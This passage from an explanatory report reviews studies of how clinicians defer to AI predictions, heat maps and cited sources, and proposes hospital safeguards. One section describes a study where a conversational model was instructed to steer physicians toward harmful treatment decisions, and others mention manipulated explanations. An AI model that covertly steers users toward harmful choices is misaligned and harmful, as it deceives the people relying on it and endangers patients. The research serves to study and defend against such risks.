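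Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease themselves, and report that wrong advice did not mislead them in the same way. This finding offers limited reassurance, because there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. They saw about 380 cases with wrong predictions across eight versions of the experiment, and at that rate they would have got about 44 right alone, or five or six in each version.

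Both groups did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own judgement. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department (Columbia DBMI), physicians deferred particularly strongly when the written explanation came first. Medical students deferred more than experienced physicians.

Citations can have a similar effect. The preprint *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a dermatology assistant that quotes passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. For each question, they then saw the assistant's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

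When physicians had first answered correctly and the assistant was wrong, those who thought none of its sources supported the wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians' ratings of the sources were not randomly assigned. Physicians who already doubted their first answer may have been more likely both to rate a source as supportive and to switch, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

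Chanda and colleagues suggest that software could require an explicit check before anyone revises an answer. Their experiment came close to this by requiring physicians to rate every source first, but most of those who saw support for a wrong answer still gave up the right one. A more promising suggestion is for the software to show whether a passage proves the answer or only covers the same disease.

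### False explanations beside correct predictions

None of these trials showed clinicians a manipulated heat map beside a correct prediction, the attack described earlier. Some indirect evidence suggests that they might not recognise one. Jin and colleagues asked the neurosurgeons to rate from 0 to 10 how closely each heat map matched their own judgement. Ratings of the same map typically differed from its average by two or three points. One map for a correct prediction averaged 3.1, while a map for a prediction counted as wrong averaged 6.7. In another study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

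A tester could directly measure whether clinicians notice a wrong explanation by showing them some correct predictions with another patient's heat map. Clinicians would mark any map they distrusted, and the tester would compare how often they marked swapped and genuine maps. The tester should also record treatment decisions, such as where to take a biopsy, because a false map can change those without changing the diagnosis.

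### An assistant instructed to mislead

Unlike a fixed heat map, a conversational assistant can respond to a doctor's doubts. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when such an assistant is set up to mislead its user. In the study, 225 physicians from 42 countries made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised neurocritical care cases. Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing it. The researchers had instructed the model to steer physicians towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

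| Result | Aligned assistant | Adversarial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

The percentages come from 2,485 decision points. Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians from making harmful decisions. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 did report something unusual, so a vague suspicion did not reliably prevent harmful decisions. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

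The study is an October 2026 preprint that tested simulated decisions in one field of medicine. In real care, nurses, colleagues or the patient's response to treatment could expose a bad plan. The 2% is for physicians who received good advice, and the abstract gives no result for physicians working without AI. The results apply to an assistant that someone has deliberately made to mislead its users, for example with malicious instructions of the kind that Yang, Jin and colleagues tested, so they do not estimate how often ordinary assistants mislead doctors.

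### Explanations that helped

The two imaging studies that found a safety benefit both used explanations designed to make clinicians compare alternatives. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved their accuracy and their ability to judge when to trust the model. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

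A heat map shows where the model found support for its answer, so it gives the doctor little reason to consider another one. Contrasting evidence gives the doctor such a reason. This account is plausible but rests on two small studies, both with Cabitza as first author. Showing similar cases does not reliably help people notice errors either. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, when the model was wrong, lay people lost more accuracy if they saw similar cases than if they saw only the prediction. All the similar images carried the label the model had predicted, so they could only support its answer.

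Counterfactuals, another comparative method, show how an image would have to change for the model to change its prediction. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study with 118 participants as the strongest evidence for counterfactuals. The participants preferred them to heat maps, but they were not medical experts, and their preference does not show that they would catch more errors with them.

### What a hospital can do

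The simplest measure is to have clinicians record their own judgement before the software shows its prediction. This takes time, and clinicians can still accept wrong advice afterwards. The neurosurgeons and dermatologists who did so had all answered first.

Showing a model's uncertainty is sensible but has limits. Even the simplest display in Xu and colleagues' experiment included the model's confidence, and lay people still lost 14.6 points when the model was wrong. Confidence can stay high on damaged images, as it did for the vision transformer in the malaria study. A hospital should therefore check whether low confidence identifies errors on its own degraded images before asking doctors to rely on confidence scores.

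Software should flag inputs it can recognise as poor, such as a blurred scan, a missing laboratory value that has been filled in, or a file that fails a security check. The warning needs to identify the problem so that the clinician can repeat the scan or order the missing test. The hospital could also hide the prediction for flagged inputs, but that would hide correct predictions too. In the neurosurgeon study, doctors who saw the prediction and heat map gave 7 fewer right answers in the 89 decisions where the model was wrong, and 40 more in the 670 where it was right. At those rates, hiding flagged predictions would lead to more right answers only if more than about 43% of those predictions were wrong.

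The hospital should record every case in which a clinician overrides the model, along with the clinician's first answer, the model's prediction, the explanation shown and the software version. Reviewers can then compare each override with the final diagnosis. They should not assume that the doctor was right, because the neurosurgeons were wrong in 54 of the 97 decisions where their final answer differed from the model's.

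A review of overrides alone would also miss the errors that clinicians accepted. In the same study, the doctor and the model gave the same wrong answer in 46 of 662 decisions, so a random sample of 100 accepted predictions would contain about seven errors. The hospital needs such a sample to interpret its override rate, because a drop in overrides could mean either that the model has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it.
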